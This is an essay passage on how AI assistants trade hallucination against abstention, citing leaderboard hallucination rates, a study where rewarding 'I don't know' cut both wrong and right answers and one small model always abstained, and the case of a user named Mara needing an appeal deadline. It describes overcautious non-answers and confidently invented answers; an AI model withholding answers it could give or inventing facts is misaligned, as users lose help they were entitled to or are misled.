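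A low error rate isn't enough to make a model useful. Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model didn't get right, including those it answered partially or not at all. MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, had the lowest rate, 1%, on an earlier version of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard. A program that always printed "I don't know" would score 0%. In its October 2026 index of overall ability, Artificial Analysis (2026) gives accuracy on this test a weight of 10% and avoiding hallucinations 5%, so a model can't do well on both by declining every question.

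Training a model to abstain can also reduce the number of questions it answers correctly. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on multiple-choice medical questions, with 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and a variable reward for "I don't know". With that reward at 0.3, Qwen-3-4B's wrong answers fell from 32.5% to 10.3%, but its right answers also fell from 67.5% to 48.0%. Per hundred questions, that is 22.2 fewer wrong answers and 19.5 fewer right ones, which is worthwhile if an error does nearly as much harm as a right answer does good. The smaller Granite model learned to answer "I don't know" every time. The researchers tested on only about 100 questions, so the exact figures are uncertain.

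Users lose something each time a model withholds a right answer. Mara may ask a friend who knows less, or put off the appeal until she forgets it. Users who often get "I don't know" may also move to an assistant that guesses more, and if it words its guesses confidently, they may think it is better.

### More useful replies

The assistant should usually search before stating a deadline or saying "I don't know". A search that takes a few seconds and finds the current regulation can replace a guess the assistant is 90% sure of with an answer Mara can check. The short wait burdens her much less than an error or a non-answer would.

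If an AI can't answer because the question is unclear, it should ask for clarification. Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for, and each confidently invented a different wrong answer. They suggest that a reliable human assistant would have admitted not knowing or asked for more context. Mara's assistant could ask which benefit the letter refuses and the date on the letter. It shouldn't ask for details that wouldn't change its answer, since every extra question takes her time and may make her give up.

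The assistant may also know part of the answer. In an example of Grice's, someone planning a trip asks where a friend lives and hears "Somewhere in the South of France". The traveller would like more detail, but the speaker can't give it without saying something he lacks evidence for. The assistant might know that the limit is either 14 or 30 days, depending on the benefit. It could say so and tell Mara to post her appeal within 14 days. If she was already on day 20, it should tell her that she may still be in time and should send the appeal at once. Either reply would help her more than "I don't know", without claiming to know which limit applies.

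When the assistant has no reliable information about the deadline, it can name a better source. "Consult a professional" is little help to someone who can't afford one, but the assistant can remind Mara to check her refusal letter. A referral is also an assertion, though, and if the assistant invents a telephone number for the benefits office, Mara could waste the days she has left.

The company can find out whether such replies work by asking a sample of users, with their permission, what they did next. If most found the deadline within minutes, declining did them little harm. If many gave up, declining does more harm than the company assumed when it set the threshold t, and the company should lower t or give users more help.
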